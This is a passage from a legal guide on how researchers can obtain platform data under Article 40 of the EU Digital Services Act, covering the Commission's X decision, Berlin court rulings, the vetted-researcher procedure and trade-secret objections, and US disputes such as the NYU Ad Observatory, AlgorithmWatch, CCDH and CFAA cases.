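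The APIs also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's API offered 32 of the 186 data fields that its web page received, and for an Instagram post the API offered 100 of 236. Many of the missing fields record the platform's own decisions, such as moderation labels and signs that it has shown a post to fewer people. Researchers would most want these fields when investigating whether the platform, rather than its users, caused a problem.

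The test accounts may not have seen what typical users saw, and election periods probably contain more posts that a platform later removes. So the percentages may not apply to ordinary months or to X. But a gap of almost half is too large to assume that a research API returns a fair sample. Other researchers have found further faults by scraping. Keller reports that videos uploaded on Saturdays dominate the supposedly representative selection in TikTok's API, which also leaves out TikTok's own videos and Taylor Swift's.

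### What a platform may still do

The technical checks that the Commission allows will sometimes block eligible researchers, because a platform can't distinguish a doctoral student from a data broker by their traffic. According to Marsh and Seiling, a blocked researcher would have to contact the platform, show that they meet the conditions and ask it to allow their IP address.

Researchers can reduce that risk by asking in advance, even though the Commission doesn't require it. A team with months to spare may prefer the certainty, but if the study concerns an election three weeks away, it may be better to start collecting data and have the documents ready in case the platform objects.

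Unlike the Copyright Directive's research exception, Article 40(12) has no rule on what happens to a contract term that conflicts with it. The Commission can fine a company for such a term, but a national court hearing a contract claim would have to decide for itself whether the term binds the researcher. Since an EU regulation takes precedence over national contract law, the court should refuse to enforce a term that the regulation forbids. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

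### Whether a personalised feed is public

The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible". A post that anyone can open without an account clearly qualifies, but it's hard to say whether a feed that the platform assembles for one user after login does. Such feeds matter most for research on recommendations.

A platform could argue that such a feed is private, like an inbox, because only the account holder sees it. This argument is weak for most of the contents, since a video with its own public page doesn't become private when the platform recommends it to somebody. The selection itself, such as which video the platform put third for this user on this day, exists only inside the account. Posts from friends with private accounts are not public, and a researcher should leave them out.

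Bekavac and Palmieri argue that everything a platform actively recommends should count as public, and so should the data it sends to the user's device. They say the term would lose its meaning if it excluded content that a platform pushes into millions of feeds. They would protect privacy through safeguards on how researchers handle the data. A narrower definition would also let companies decide how much researchers can see. A company could put its pages behind a login or raise the follower count at which an account becomes "public". Meta has changed its definition three times since launching its research API.

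The Commission's X decision didn't settle whether Article 40(12) covers data that only logged-in users can see, but its reasoning favours including such data. The Commission justified scraping partly by the need to test how certain actions influence users' timelines, which a researcher can hardly do without logging in. That justification would make little sense if Article 40(12) excluded timelines. A court could still treat the remarks about timelines as an illustration and limit the right to pages that anyone can open.

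Even if feeds are public, a team with test accounts may still face rules against false names and birthdays. The Commission objected to X's ban on independent access, but its analysis of that ban did not address those rules. A platform could accept that researchers may record a feed and still require them to give truthful details when they open an account.

### X's compliance and its appeal

X has agreed to change its terms while it fights the fine. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access, and stop prohibiting them by contract from scraping public data. The Commission accepted X's action plan in mid-July 2026 after clarifying several points. A month earlier, the Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators sit, had found the plan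 insufficient, largely because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit it.

X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. X's published summary of its October 2026 terms doesn't mention an exemption for researchers. Anyone who plans to rely on one will need to check the terms in force on the day they start.

Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised only to stop forbidding scraping in its contract, so the promise's value will depend on whether X blocks eligible researchers by technical means. They doubt that the audit will help much if the auditor merely confirms that a form and a revised contract exist. They want the auditor to compare what the API returns with what users see.

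X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), the US Justice Department said on 24 September 2026 that it had applied to support X in the case. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had a solid case and was ready to defend it.

A ruling for X wouldn't necessarily revive the scraping ban. During the investigation, X complained at length about procedure, including that only its outside advisers could see most of the Commission's file, in a data room open for five working days. If the court annulled the decision on such procedural grounds, it might never decide what Article 40(12) means. If it instead held that "give access" doesn't cover scraping, researchers studying any very large platform would lose their best argument against a contractual ban.

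### Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT

The decision binds only X, but the Commission has taken similar positions elsewhere. The online marketplace AliExpress gave binding commitments that include scraping as a means of access, according to Verfassungsblog. The Commission opened proceedings that cover researcher access against TikTok in February 2024 and against Facebook and Instagram that April. By October 2025 it had reached the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta were breaching Article 40(12).

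A company can reply to preliminary findings or offer changes, and the European Commission appears to have made no final decision on researcher access at either company by early December 2026. Meta has settled a different part of its dispute, over how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*). A researcher who scrapes Facebook can therefore rely on the reasoning in the X decision but has no ruling against Meta's own terms.

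The article now also covers an AI assistant, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated under the DSA in August 2026. According to a conference talk by Katrin Weller, reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for very large AI services. About 25 services are now designated. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, so for ChatGPT they begin around December 2026.

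It is unclear which of ChatGPT's data is public, and the dispute is much the same as the one over personalised feeds. An assistant writes most of its answers when somebody asks, whereas a social network displays posts that already exist. If "publicly accessible" means what any member of the public could obtain by using the service, the answers qualify, and researchers could collect thousands of them to see, for instance, how the assistant responds to questions about dieting. If it means material already on display, Article 40(12) gives researchers very little.

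### Suing for access in Berlin

The Commission watches for systematic breaches of Article 40(12) but doesn't decide individual disputes, and it took more than two years to reach a decision on X. A researcher who needs data sooner has to go to a national court, and two cases in Berlin have tested whether that works. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, brought both against X with the help of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), which litigates on civil rights.

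The first case concerned the German election of February 2025. Less than 72 hours after the two groups filed their claim, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data (Euronews, 2025). X objected, and after a hearing in May the same court ruled against DRI. It accepted that it had jurisdiction but held that DRI had waited too long to sue. German courts usually expect applicants for an urgent order to file within a month or two of learning of the problem.

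DRI then applied for data on the Hungarian election of April 2026, and this time it gave X strict deadlines. X refused on 12 December 2025, and DRI went to court five days later. On 23 December a different judge at the Regional Court dismissed the application for lack of jurisdiction (Berlin Court of Appeal, 2026). DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the appeal court ordered X to give DRI access through the API, without a quota, until 30 June.

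Jurisdiction was the main obstacle. Under EU rules, a claimant normally sues a company where it is established. For X and most other large platforms, that is Ireland, where litigation is expensive. Claimants can sue elsewhere for a tort (a civil wrong other than breach of contract), and the appeal court treated the refusal to provide data as a tort. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by staff of DRI and GFF, argues that few researchers could enforce the right at all if they had to sue in Ireland.

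The appeal court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers their own right, which they can enforce in court. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. It found DRI's security measures adequate and its request for six months of public data, three on either side of the election, proportionate. That gives other election researchers a rough guide to what they can ask for.

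The winners acknowledge that the ruling has limits. It came in urgent proceedings, and other German courts don't have to follow it. X had asked the Berlin Court of Appeal to refer the case to the CJEU if the court found that it had jurisdiction. The court granted the order instead, so courts in other countries have no EU-wide ruling to apply. DRI also wanted data from the API, so the judges didn't have to decide whether it could have scraped X against the terms. Still, if Article 40(12) gives researchers an enforceable right, they can presumably raise it as a defence when a platform sues them for scraping.

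The remedy is narrow. DRI got its order about two months after X's refusal and two months before the vote. It had experienced lawyers, and the date of the vote made the urgency obvious. Researchers studying dieting videos would have no such deadline, so they would find it harder to show that they can't wait for an ordinary trial.

### The hashtag scraper under Article 40(12)

Suppose again that the doctoral student runs the hashtag scraper, without logging in, to record videos and view counts.

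| Requirement | How the study can meet it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Very large platform | The Commission has designated the platform | Adding a smaller site for comparison, which Article 40(12) wouldn't cover |
| Publicly accessible data | Any visitor can open the videos and see the view counts | Collecting comments that appear only after login |
| Commercial independence | The university runs the study without company money | A grant from a rival platform |
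| Disclosure of funding | The team names its funders in a protocol before it starts | Leaving out a sponsor who pays for the student's post |
| Data security | The team encrypts the files and limits who can open them | Keeping videos of identifiable teenagers on a shared drive |
| Necessity and proportionality | The list of hashtags and the period are fixed in advance | Copying everything the scraper can reach in case it proves useful |
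| Systemic risk only | The team measures content that may harm minors, a risk that Article 34 covers | Reusing the dataset for a paper on marketing |

The hashtag data should meet the last requirement, even though it can't answer the team's question about 16-year-old girls. Article 40(12) requires only that the research contribute to understanding a risk, and measuring how much weight-loss content exists and how popular it is gives the team a baseline for its other results.

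If the study meets all seven requirements, the company shouldn't be able to enforce its scraping ban against the student, whether or not browsing the site created a contract. Article 40(12) also covers the view counts, which the Copyright Directive's mining exception may not cover. But the article doesn't mention copyright, so the team still needs the mining exception for its copies of the videos.

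On the Commission's reading, the team doesn't have to ask the platform first, but it should prepare as if it did. A short dated file with the protocol, the funders, the security measures and the reason for choosing each hashtag would show that the student met the conditions from the first day. If the platform blocks the scraper, the team can send that file and ask for access. Until it gets an answer, it shouldn't disguise the scraper to get around the block, because the Commission allows platforms to make such checks and evading one could weaken the team's copyright defence.

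## Requesting internal data when the company claims confidentiality

A platform's records of what it recommended to each user aren't public, so Article 40(12) of the DSA probably gives researchers no right to them. Article 40(4) to (11) creates a separate procedure for internal data. A national regulator checks the researchers and their project and, if they meet the conditions, sends the company a "reasoned request", which obliges the company to give them access. The company can object that access would expose trade secrets, but the regulator rules on the objection.

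The procedure became usable on 29 October 2025, when *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect. The regulation sets out the forms, deadlines and safeguards.

### Who applies, and to whom

Applicants must belong to a research organisation as the Copyright Directive defines it. Newspapers and most campaign groups therefore can't use this route, although they may qualify for access to public data. Researchers outside the EU can apply, according to Katrin Weller's September 2026 talk, as reported by Bruns. A study of two platforms needs two applications.

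Each member state has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply there directly or through their own country's coordinator, which makes a first assessment and forwards the file. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own coordinator because it expects many applications. It accepts documents only in English or Irish, so a team in Germany or France may have to translate its paperwork.

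### What the application must prove

The Irish regulator summarises the legal test in seven conditions. Five largely match those for public data under Article 40(12): commercial independence, disclosed funding, data security, proportionality and a focus on systemic risks in the EU. For internal data, the research may also assess the measures that platforms take against those risks. The other two conditions require each researcher to belong to a research organisation and to commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

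Some of these conditions are easy to document. An employment contract proves affiliation, and a signed declaration can establish independence. The application should state the amount and duration of funding and any pending grant decisions.

Requests for personal data take more work. The team must name its legal basis under the GDPR and show that it has assessed the risks to the people concerned. The university can confirm in a letter that the team has access to secure facilities. According to Weller, applicants must also follow ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security. A large university may already have a certified data centre, but a small institute probably doesn't.

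Researchers must also explain why public data isn't enough. The delegated regulation doesn't rule out requests for data available elsewhere, but applicants must justify them, for instance with evidence that the other source is unreliable. Audits that found large gaps in Meta's and TikTok's research APIs could serve as such evidence.

### Asking for data that outsiders have never seen

An application must describe the requested data, including its format and scope. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* points out that researchers have to do this without knowing what the platforms collect. A team can't easily request a database column if nobody outside the company knows it exists.

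To address this, the delegated regulation requires every very large platform to publish a catalogue describing its data, how the data is structured, and how the platform suggests giving access to it. The catalogue should cover, in particular, data on the risks that the company has identified in its annual assessments. Weller described the catalogues published so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers may still request data that the catalogues omit, and a company's suggestions about access don't bind the regulator.

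The examples in the regulation's recital 13 are more helpful to applicants. They include records of what individual users saw and how they reacted, data used to personalise recommendations, changelogs of content moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares the outcomes. Researchers had specifically asked for A/B test results, which can show the effect of a change to the recommender. Outsiders otherwise have to estimate that effect with test accounts.

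Annabell (2026) notes in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and argues that companies use this gap to narrow the word to predefined, aggregated datasets. The examples in recital 13 contradict this reading because they include the history of what one person saw, which is neither aggregated nor anonymous. Source code and model weights aren't among the examples, so a request for code would be harder to defend. The list isn't exhaustive, but an applicant would have to show why the research needs code when output data might answer the question.

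### How the data reaches the researchers

The coordinator has 80 working days, or about four months, to send the company a reasoned request or tell the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date, and the regulation sets no maximum.

A reasoned request specifies when access begins and ends and how the company must provide it. The company might send the data to the researchers through an interface, or the coordinator might require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data on a server that someone else controls and don't receive a copy. The environment's operator must give each researcher a separate login, keep access logs, and supply enough computing power for the project.

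The platform can itself be the operator. It might then learn which comparisons the researchers ran, including ones they decided not to publish, depending on what the logs record. A team that worries about this should propose a third-party operator, such as a national statistics office or a university data centre. The coordinator has to consider the proposal but needn't accept it.

Once access begins, the company must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It may not impose storage, deletion or analytical software rules that could hinder the research, unless the reasoned request mentions them. This is a big improvement on the deletion duties in X's ordinary API agreement.

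The coordinator can still require a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers should read its definition of confidential information closely. If the definition covers "all results derived from the data", the agreement conflicts with their commitment to publish. Researchers could ask the coordinator to state in the reasoned request that aggregate findings aren't confidential.

### When the company invokes trade secrets

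Within 15 days of receiving a reasoned request, the company may ask the coordinator to amend it. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the two permitted grounds: the company doesn't have access to the data, or giving access "will lead to significant vulnerabilities" in the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets.

Under this wording, the company must show both that the data contains a trade secret and that access would create a significant vulnerability in how that secret is protected. Suppose a table of recommendations by age group meets the legal definition of a trade secret. If three vetted researchers analyse it on a secure server and publish only percentages, a rival is unlikely to learn much. The company would have to explain how the secret could leak despite these precautions.

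Under the delegated regulation, the coordinator must consider whether the company has substantiated the alleged vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned form of access already reduces it. The coordinator must also take trade secrets into account earlier, when it chooses the form of access, so a company that objects later has to explain why that choice doesn't protect it well enough.

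Under Article 40(6) of the DSA, the company must also propose an alternative, which can be another way to provide the same data or different data that is appropriate and sufficient for the research.

Recital 97 of the DSA requires requests to respect trade secrets, but also states that a company's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs. Under Recital 21 of the delegated regulation, commercial considerations can justify changing how researchers get the data, for example with stricter security, but are not a ground for automatic refusal. Both recitals fit the wording of Article 40(5), which provides only for amending a request.

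According to Weller, platforms had resisted the access rules, arguing that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it negligently. They also wanted researchers held accountable for any misuse. Weller replied, as the Commission had in the X case, that platforms sell such data to customers. This reply is strong for posts and engagement figures but weaker for A/B tests and personalisation data, which a company has more reason to keep even from customers.

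#### Who decides, and how long it can take

The coordinator decides on the amendment within 15 days. It must tell the researchers that the company has objected, and it may ask them for information. But the regulation doesn't require it to show them the company's arguments, so they may have to defend their request without knowing exactly what those arguments are. If the company withholds information the coordinator asks for, the coordinator decides without it, so a vague claim of secrecy should fail.

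A company that disagrees with the outcome can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and it may invite the researchers to join. If the two sides do not reach an agreement, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Request for an amendment | Company | 15 days |
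| Decision on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choice of mediator and start of mediation | Company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Company and coordinator, with the researchers if invited | 40 working days |

If everyone uses the full time allowed, this takes nearly eight months, not counting public holidays, extensions or the time the company then gets to deliver the data.

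Either side can also go to court at any point. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, warns companies that if they think a researcher is entitled to no data at all, they may have to appeal in Ireland as soon as the reasoned request arrives. Disputes over eligibility or secrecy may therefore go to court as well as through the 15-day amendment procedure.

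### How courts have weighed secrecy against disclosure

Two court rulings from 2025 on other laws suggest how a judge might approach a claim of secrecy.

#### An unexplained credit refusal in Vienna

A mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dun & Bradstreet told her little and invoked a trade secret.

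An Austrian court ruled for her in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought the company had already told her enough. Her next case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the case file, the information the company had given her indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

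The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied, but not to the algorithm itself. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't satisfy the law, because most people couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

The CJEU held that a company can't refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires the authority or court to weigh the interests in each case.

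The right is of little direct use to researchers because it belongs to the person a decision affects and covers only decisions with serious effects. A platform would argue that recommending a dieting video has no such effect, and for a single video it would probably be correct. Volunteers could still obtain explanations of credit scores or automated job rejections and share them with researchers, which would help studies of those systems more than studies of feeds.

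The ruling's reasoning on secrecy is more useful. If a company can't decide its own trade-secret claim when one customer asks for an explanation, it would be strange to let it decide when a regulator has already approved a study of risks to millions of people. The DSA already gives that decision to the coordinator, and the ruling should make it harder for a company to withhold from the coordinator the information it says is secret.

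#### The source code of a Spanish benefit system

Spain offers poorer households a discount on electricity. Suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies, and it returns a result but usually no reasons. Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018 after finding what it believed were errors, including wrongful refusals to widows (Civio, 2025). The authorities agreed to release technical specifications and test results, but not the code. Two courts ruled for the government.

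Spain's Supreme Court overturned those decisions in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) and ordered the government to hand over the code. The government had relied on its copyright in the program and on public security. The court replied that copyright mainly protects a creator's investment and reward, and that this purpose carries little weight when the state writes a program to perform a public duty. It also held that the risk of misuse didn't justify secrecy, especially since a confidentiality undertaking or a ban on redistribution could reduce that risk.

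The security argument had better evidence. Government experts had reported that publishing source code makes the weaknesses of any program more severe, and BOSCO connects to databases that record disabilities and whether an applicant is a victim of gender violence. The Supreme Court accepted the finding but noted that it applied to all software, so if a general risk were enough to refuse access, nobody could obtain code from a public body. The court added that outside scrutiny can expose weaknesses in time to repair them.

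The court also held that a description of how BOSCO works couldn't replace the code. Civio wanted to check whether the program applied the legal conditions correctly, and needed the program's actual instructions to do so. In the Austrian case, a plain explanation was better than a formula because the woman needed to understand and challenge a decision about herself. How much a company or public body has to disclose therefore depends heavily on why the applicant needs the information.

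The BOSCO ruling doesn't give researchers a right to a private platform's code. The court applied Spain's law on access to public information to a program the state owned, and the government didn't plead a company's trade secret. A contractor that supplied software to a ministry might have had a stronger claim to secrecy. But the court's treatment of general risks could help researchers under the DSA, where the rules also take into account whether a company has substantiated the particular harm it fears.

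Despite its clear victory, Civio reported that it still had no source code at the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment.

### What has happened since October 2025

By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable data access vetted researchers* (2026). That is a modest number for nearly seven months. A year earlier, 116 researchers had answered the Irish regulator's survey about such access. Most of the applications concerned social media, and their topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features.

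None of the 49 applications had succeeded by 16 September 2026, when Weller gave the talk. By then, the standard period of 80 working days had passed even for an application filed on 19 May, so each one must have been refused, been withdrawn or taken longer than the standard period. The published figures don't show how many fall into each group.

The best-documented refusal concerns TikTok. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the applicants report that the Irish regulator rejected their request on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because they had failed five of the seven conditions. It found, among other things, that they hadn't sufficiently justified the data and the time frames, shown they could keep the data secure, or explained what they would publish. The applicants had written about Article 40 and discussed it at conferences, so they knew the law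 better than most academics do.

One refusal can't show whether the regulator is too strict. The regulator may have been right that the application lacked detail, and a careless release of personal data early on would damage the whole procedure. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), which sets out the Irish rules, allows the regulator to ask for more information before it decides. Weller said that coordinators go through several rounds with applicants, which helps researchers fix a weak application but adds to the delay.

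No company appears to have raised the trade-secret objection yet, because it can do so only after receiving a reasoned request. Matheson, writing after the TikTok refusal, reported that the Irish regulator had not issued any. The difficulty so far has been satisfying the regulator. The limits on the confidentiality objection will remain untested in practice until a company receives the first approved request.

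### The request for the weight-loss figures

Suppose that the video platform has its EU base in Ireland. The team's application could ask for the following.

- Recommendations by group. For accounts in the EU registered as 16-year-old girls, 16-year-old boys and 21-year-old women, the number of videos the platform recommended over three months, and how many of them were weight-loss videos.
- Early recommendations. The same figures for the first 100 videos shown to each new account. Later feeds also reflect what users chose to watch, so a difference that appears at the start is better evidence that registered age or gender matters.
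- Test results. The outcome of any A/B test in that period which changed how the recommender used age or gender, limited to its effect on weight-loss videos.

In the application, the researchers would explain that public APIs don't return recommendations, that test accounts can't show what real girls receive, and that volunteers may not be typical. They would name the possible harm to minors as the systemic risk. Asking only for group totals, and leaving out very small groups, would avoid most of the privacy risk.

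The company might first reply that it has no such figures, because it has never classified videos as weight-loss content. Missing data is a permitted ground for an amendment. The team can prevent this by attaching its own list of weight-loss videos, which it could compile with the hashtag scraper, so that the company only has to count. As a fallback, the team should ask to run the count itself on pseudonymised records in a secure environment. That would involve minors' personal data and need a much fuller data protection assessment.

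The company is more likely to object that the figures would reveal how the recommender treats new users, which competitors would like to know. This objection is weak for the group totals, since a rival can't work out how to build a feed from a percentage of weight-loss videos. It is stronger for the A/B tests, because a full test report might reveal which inputs the company is experimenting with and how much each one improves watch time.

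Alternatively, an independent data centre could hold the test reports. The team would examine them there under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the change in weight-loss recommendations for each group. The company could leave the names and settings of unrelated features out of the files. If it offered only the platform's total number of weight-loss views, the coordinator should reject the offer, because the team couldn't tell from a total whether the platform shows more weight-loss content to girls than to boys.

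If the team applied in early January 2027 and the company used every step, a final decision would come around the end of August. The team could run its test accounts in the meantime.

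## Responding when a company threatens or sues

A company that wants to stop a study can change its site so the researchers' software no longer works, suspend their accounts, send a lawyer's letter, or sue. It often takes these steps in roughly that order because each costs more than the one before. Only a lawsuit requires the company to prove anything to a judge, so a study can end without a court deciding whether the company was right.

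### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica began collecting political advertisements from Facebook to learn whom they targeted. A team at New York University (NYU) later ran the project as the Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations. According to EFF, a digital rights organisation that supported the researchers, a change Facebook made to its site in January 2019 temporarily stopped the extension from collecting targeting data.

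*Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, by the Facebook product director Clark (2021), gives the company's account of what followed. Facebook warned the team in summer 2020 that the extension would breach its terms. In October it sent a formal letter demanding that the team stop scraping within 45 days. The deadline, 30 November, fell after the US presidential election. According to EFF, the letter also demanded that the team delete all the data it had collected. The team carried on, and in early August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts, apps and pages of the project and its operators.

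Facebook cited its ban on automated collection and the privacy of its users. Clark wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and gathered usernames and links to profiles, including those of people who had never installed it. EFF replied that the extension never collected personally identifying information, and that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had reviewed the code before recommending the extension.

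This disagreement may partly concern advertisers, because EFF accuses Facebook of confusing its users' privacy with secrecy for its paying customers. Somebody who pays to influence voters has a weaker claim to privacy than somebody who comments on the advertisement. Sellars (2020), in *Facebook's threat to the NYU Ad Observatory*, denied that the extension was scraping, but that is a weak defense against terms that ban automated collection, whatever it is called.

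Clark also said the ban was in line with Facebook's privacy programme under an order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC imposed the order after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data through a quiz app. Levine (2021), the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 5 August that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research" (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). EFF credits this letter with forcing Facebook to admit that the order hadn't required the ban, but Levine's wording shows that Facebook had already corrected the record.

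The FTC's reply removed one of Facebook's justifications for the ban, but the ban remained in place. Levine noted that the agency doesn't resolve individual disputes between Facebook and others. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, called on Facebook to add an exception to its terms for research that protects privacy and serves the public interest.

Facebook had offered the team another dataset, on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive than the scraped data. The researchers declined it. It may have been larger, but they couldn't use it to check Facebook's own disclosures independently. EFF also objected that Facebook's research portal required users to let the company suppress their findings.

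### Facebook and AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch launched a similar study of Instagram on 3 March 2020. Over 14 months, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that sent the group a copy of what appeared in their feeds. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people if they left text out of their posts. Facebook denied both findings. It called the research flawed in May 2020 and again in March 2021, without listing the flaws.

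In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting. It said the project broke its ban on automated collection and breached the GDPR, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures of people who had never agreed to take part. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group didn't resolve the matter.

AlgorithmWatch answered that volunteers were sharing only their own feeds, and that its published code showed its server deleting other people's data on arrival. Immediate deletion greatly reduces the risk to those people, but the GDPR also covers collecting and transmitting data, even if the recipient deletes it immediately. The group therefore still needed a legal basis for those steps. It may well have had one, but no authority or court examined the question.

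On 13 July 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted its data, although its media partners kept anonymised versions. It said an organisation of its size couldn't risk a court fight with a company worth a trillion dollars. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* includes Facebook's full reply, in which the company denied having threatened to sue and said it had contacted the group so that the research could continue in compliance with its terms.

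Both sides may have been sincere. "More formal engagement" can mean a second letter, but a small organisation has to plan for the worst case. The DSA didn't exist yet, so the group couldn't argue that EU law gave it access to public data.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, scraped posts from X for reports that criticised how the platform handled hate speech and misinformation. X sued CCDH in a US federal court in 2023. Nayar, writing for EFF, says X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the main US anti-hacking statute, and argues that X's real aim was to punish CCDH for its criticism.

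At a hearing in February 2024, X's lawyer said the case was about data security and protecting users. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Judge Charles Breyer told the lawyer he could think of little more opposed to the First Amendment, which protects free speech, than silencing people over information that was already public. He dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024, according to the Knight Institute's *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024).

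X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. EFF (2024) and other organisations filed a brief supporting CCDH that September, but the judges didn't hear the appeal until about 30 September 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the two non-profits X had sued could be liable for publishing true information. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and judges' questions don't reliably predict their decision, so CCDH can't yet treat its victory as final.

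### How far US computer-misuse law still reaches

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access, and lets companies sue for their losses. Companies used to argue that anyone who broke their terms of use lacked authorisation. Since 2020 the courts have rejected most of that argument.

The ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) covered researchers who planned to test recruitment sites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, provided that they broke only the sites' terms and got past no technical barrier. The US Supreme Court went further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use, even though the purpose was forbidden.

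In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this thinking to scraping. The company hiQ built a product for employers from public LinkedIn profiles and kept collecting them after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court thought the CFAA probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can open.

A letter from a company matters much more for researchers who work inside accounts than for those who read public pages. Brown and colleagues explain that courts have treated access through a valid user account as authorised. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures, which had users' permission to enter their accounts, lost its authorisation once Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stay out. Such a letter can therefore turn a researcher's lawful access into a possible CFAA violation.

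An August 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling may help browser plug-ins. The court lifted an order against Perplexity's AI tool, which shopped on Amazon for its users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. A data-donation plug-in also acts for a user, and if it only copies what the browser has already loaded, it does less than a tool that places orders.

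A company that sues under the CFAA must also show a loss of at least $5,000. *Van Buren* tied that loss to technological harm, such as damaged files. A study that records public posts is unlikely to cause such harm.

Researchers still face some criminal risk. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would avoid bringing CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but an audit of a recommendation feed may not count as security research. Using test accounts with false identities also carries the fraud risk that Xiao and colleagues describe.

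### Why contract claims survive

After LinkedIn lost its anti-hacking argument, a lower court ruled in November 2022 that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through its contractors' use of fake profiles. The companies settled the following month. A researcher who cites *hiQ* as proof that scraping is legal therefore leaves out the contract ruling.

To win a contract claim, a company generally has to show a valid agreement, a breach, and resulting damage. Companies have some trouble showing a valid agreement, and X recently lost a case on that point (Goldman 2026, *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*). Damage is the harder requirement when the defendant is a researcher. Companies that sue commercial scrapers usually claim they lost business to a competitor, but a university or campaign group doesn't compete with the platform.

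In the CCDH case, X sought compensation for losses caused by CCDH's reports. The court refused to count those losses, and Brown and colleagues add that the posts were already public. A company that wants compensation for a damaging report normally has to sue for defamation and show that the report was false. If X could recover the same losses through its terms of use, it could punish researchers for an accurate report because of how they collected the evidence.

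The ruling doesn't protect a researcher whose scraper slows a site or raises its costs, because the collection itself causes those losses. A court can also order someone to keep a promise even if the company has lost no money. Brown and colleagues write that free speech remains largely untested for research as a defence to a contract claim. They also note that the defendants who defeated scraping bans had typically collected only information that was public or that they could already see through ordinary use.

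### When copyright law displaces the contract

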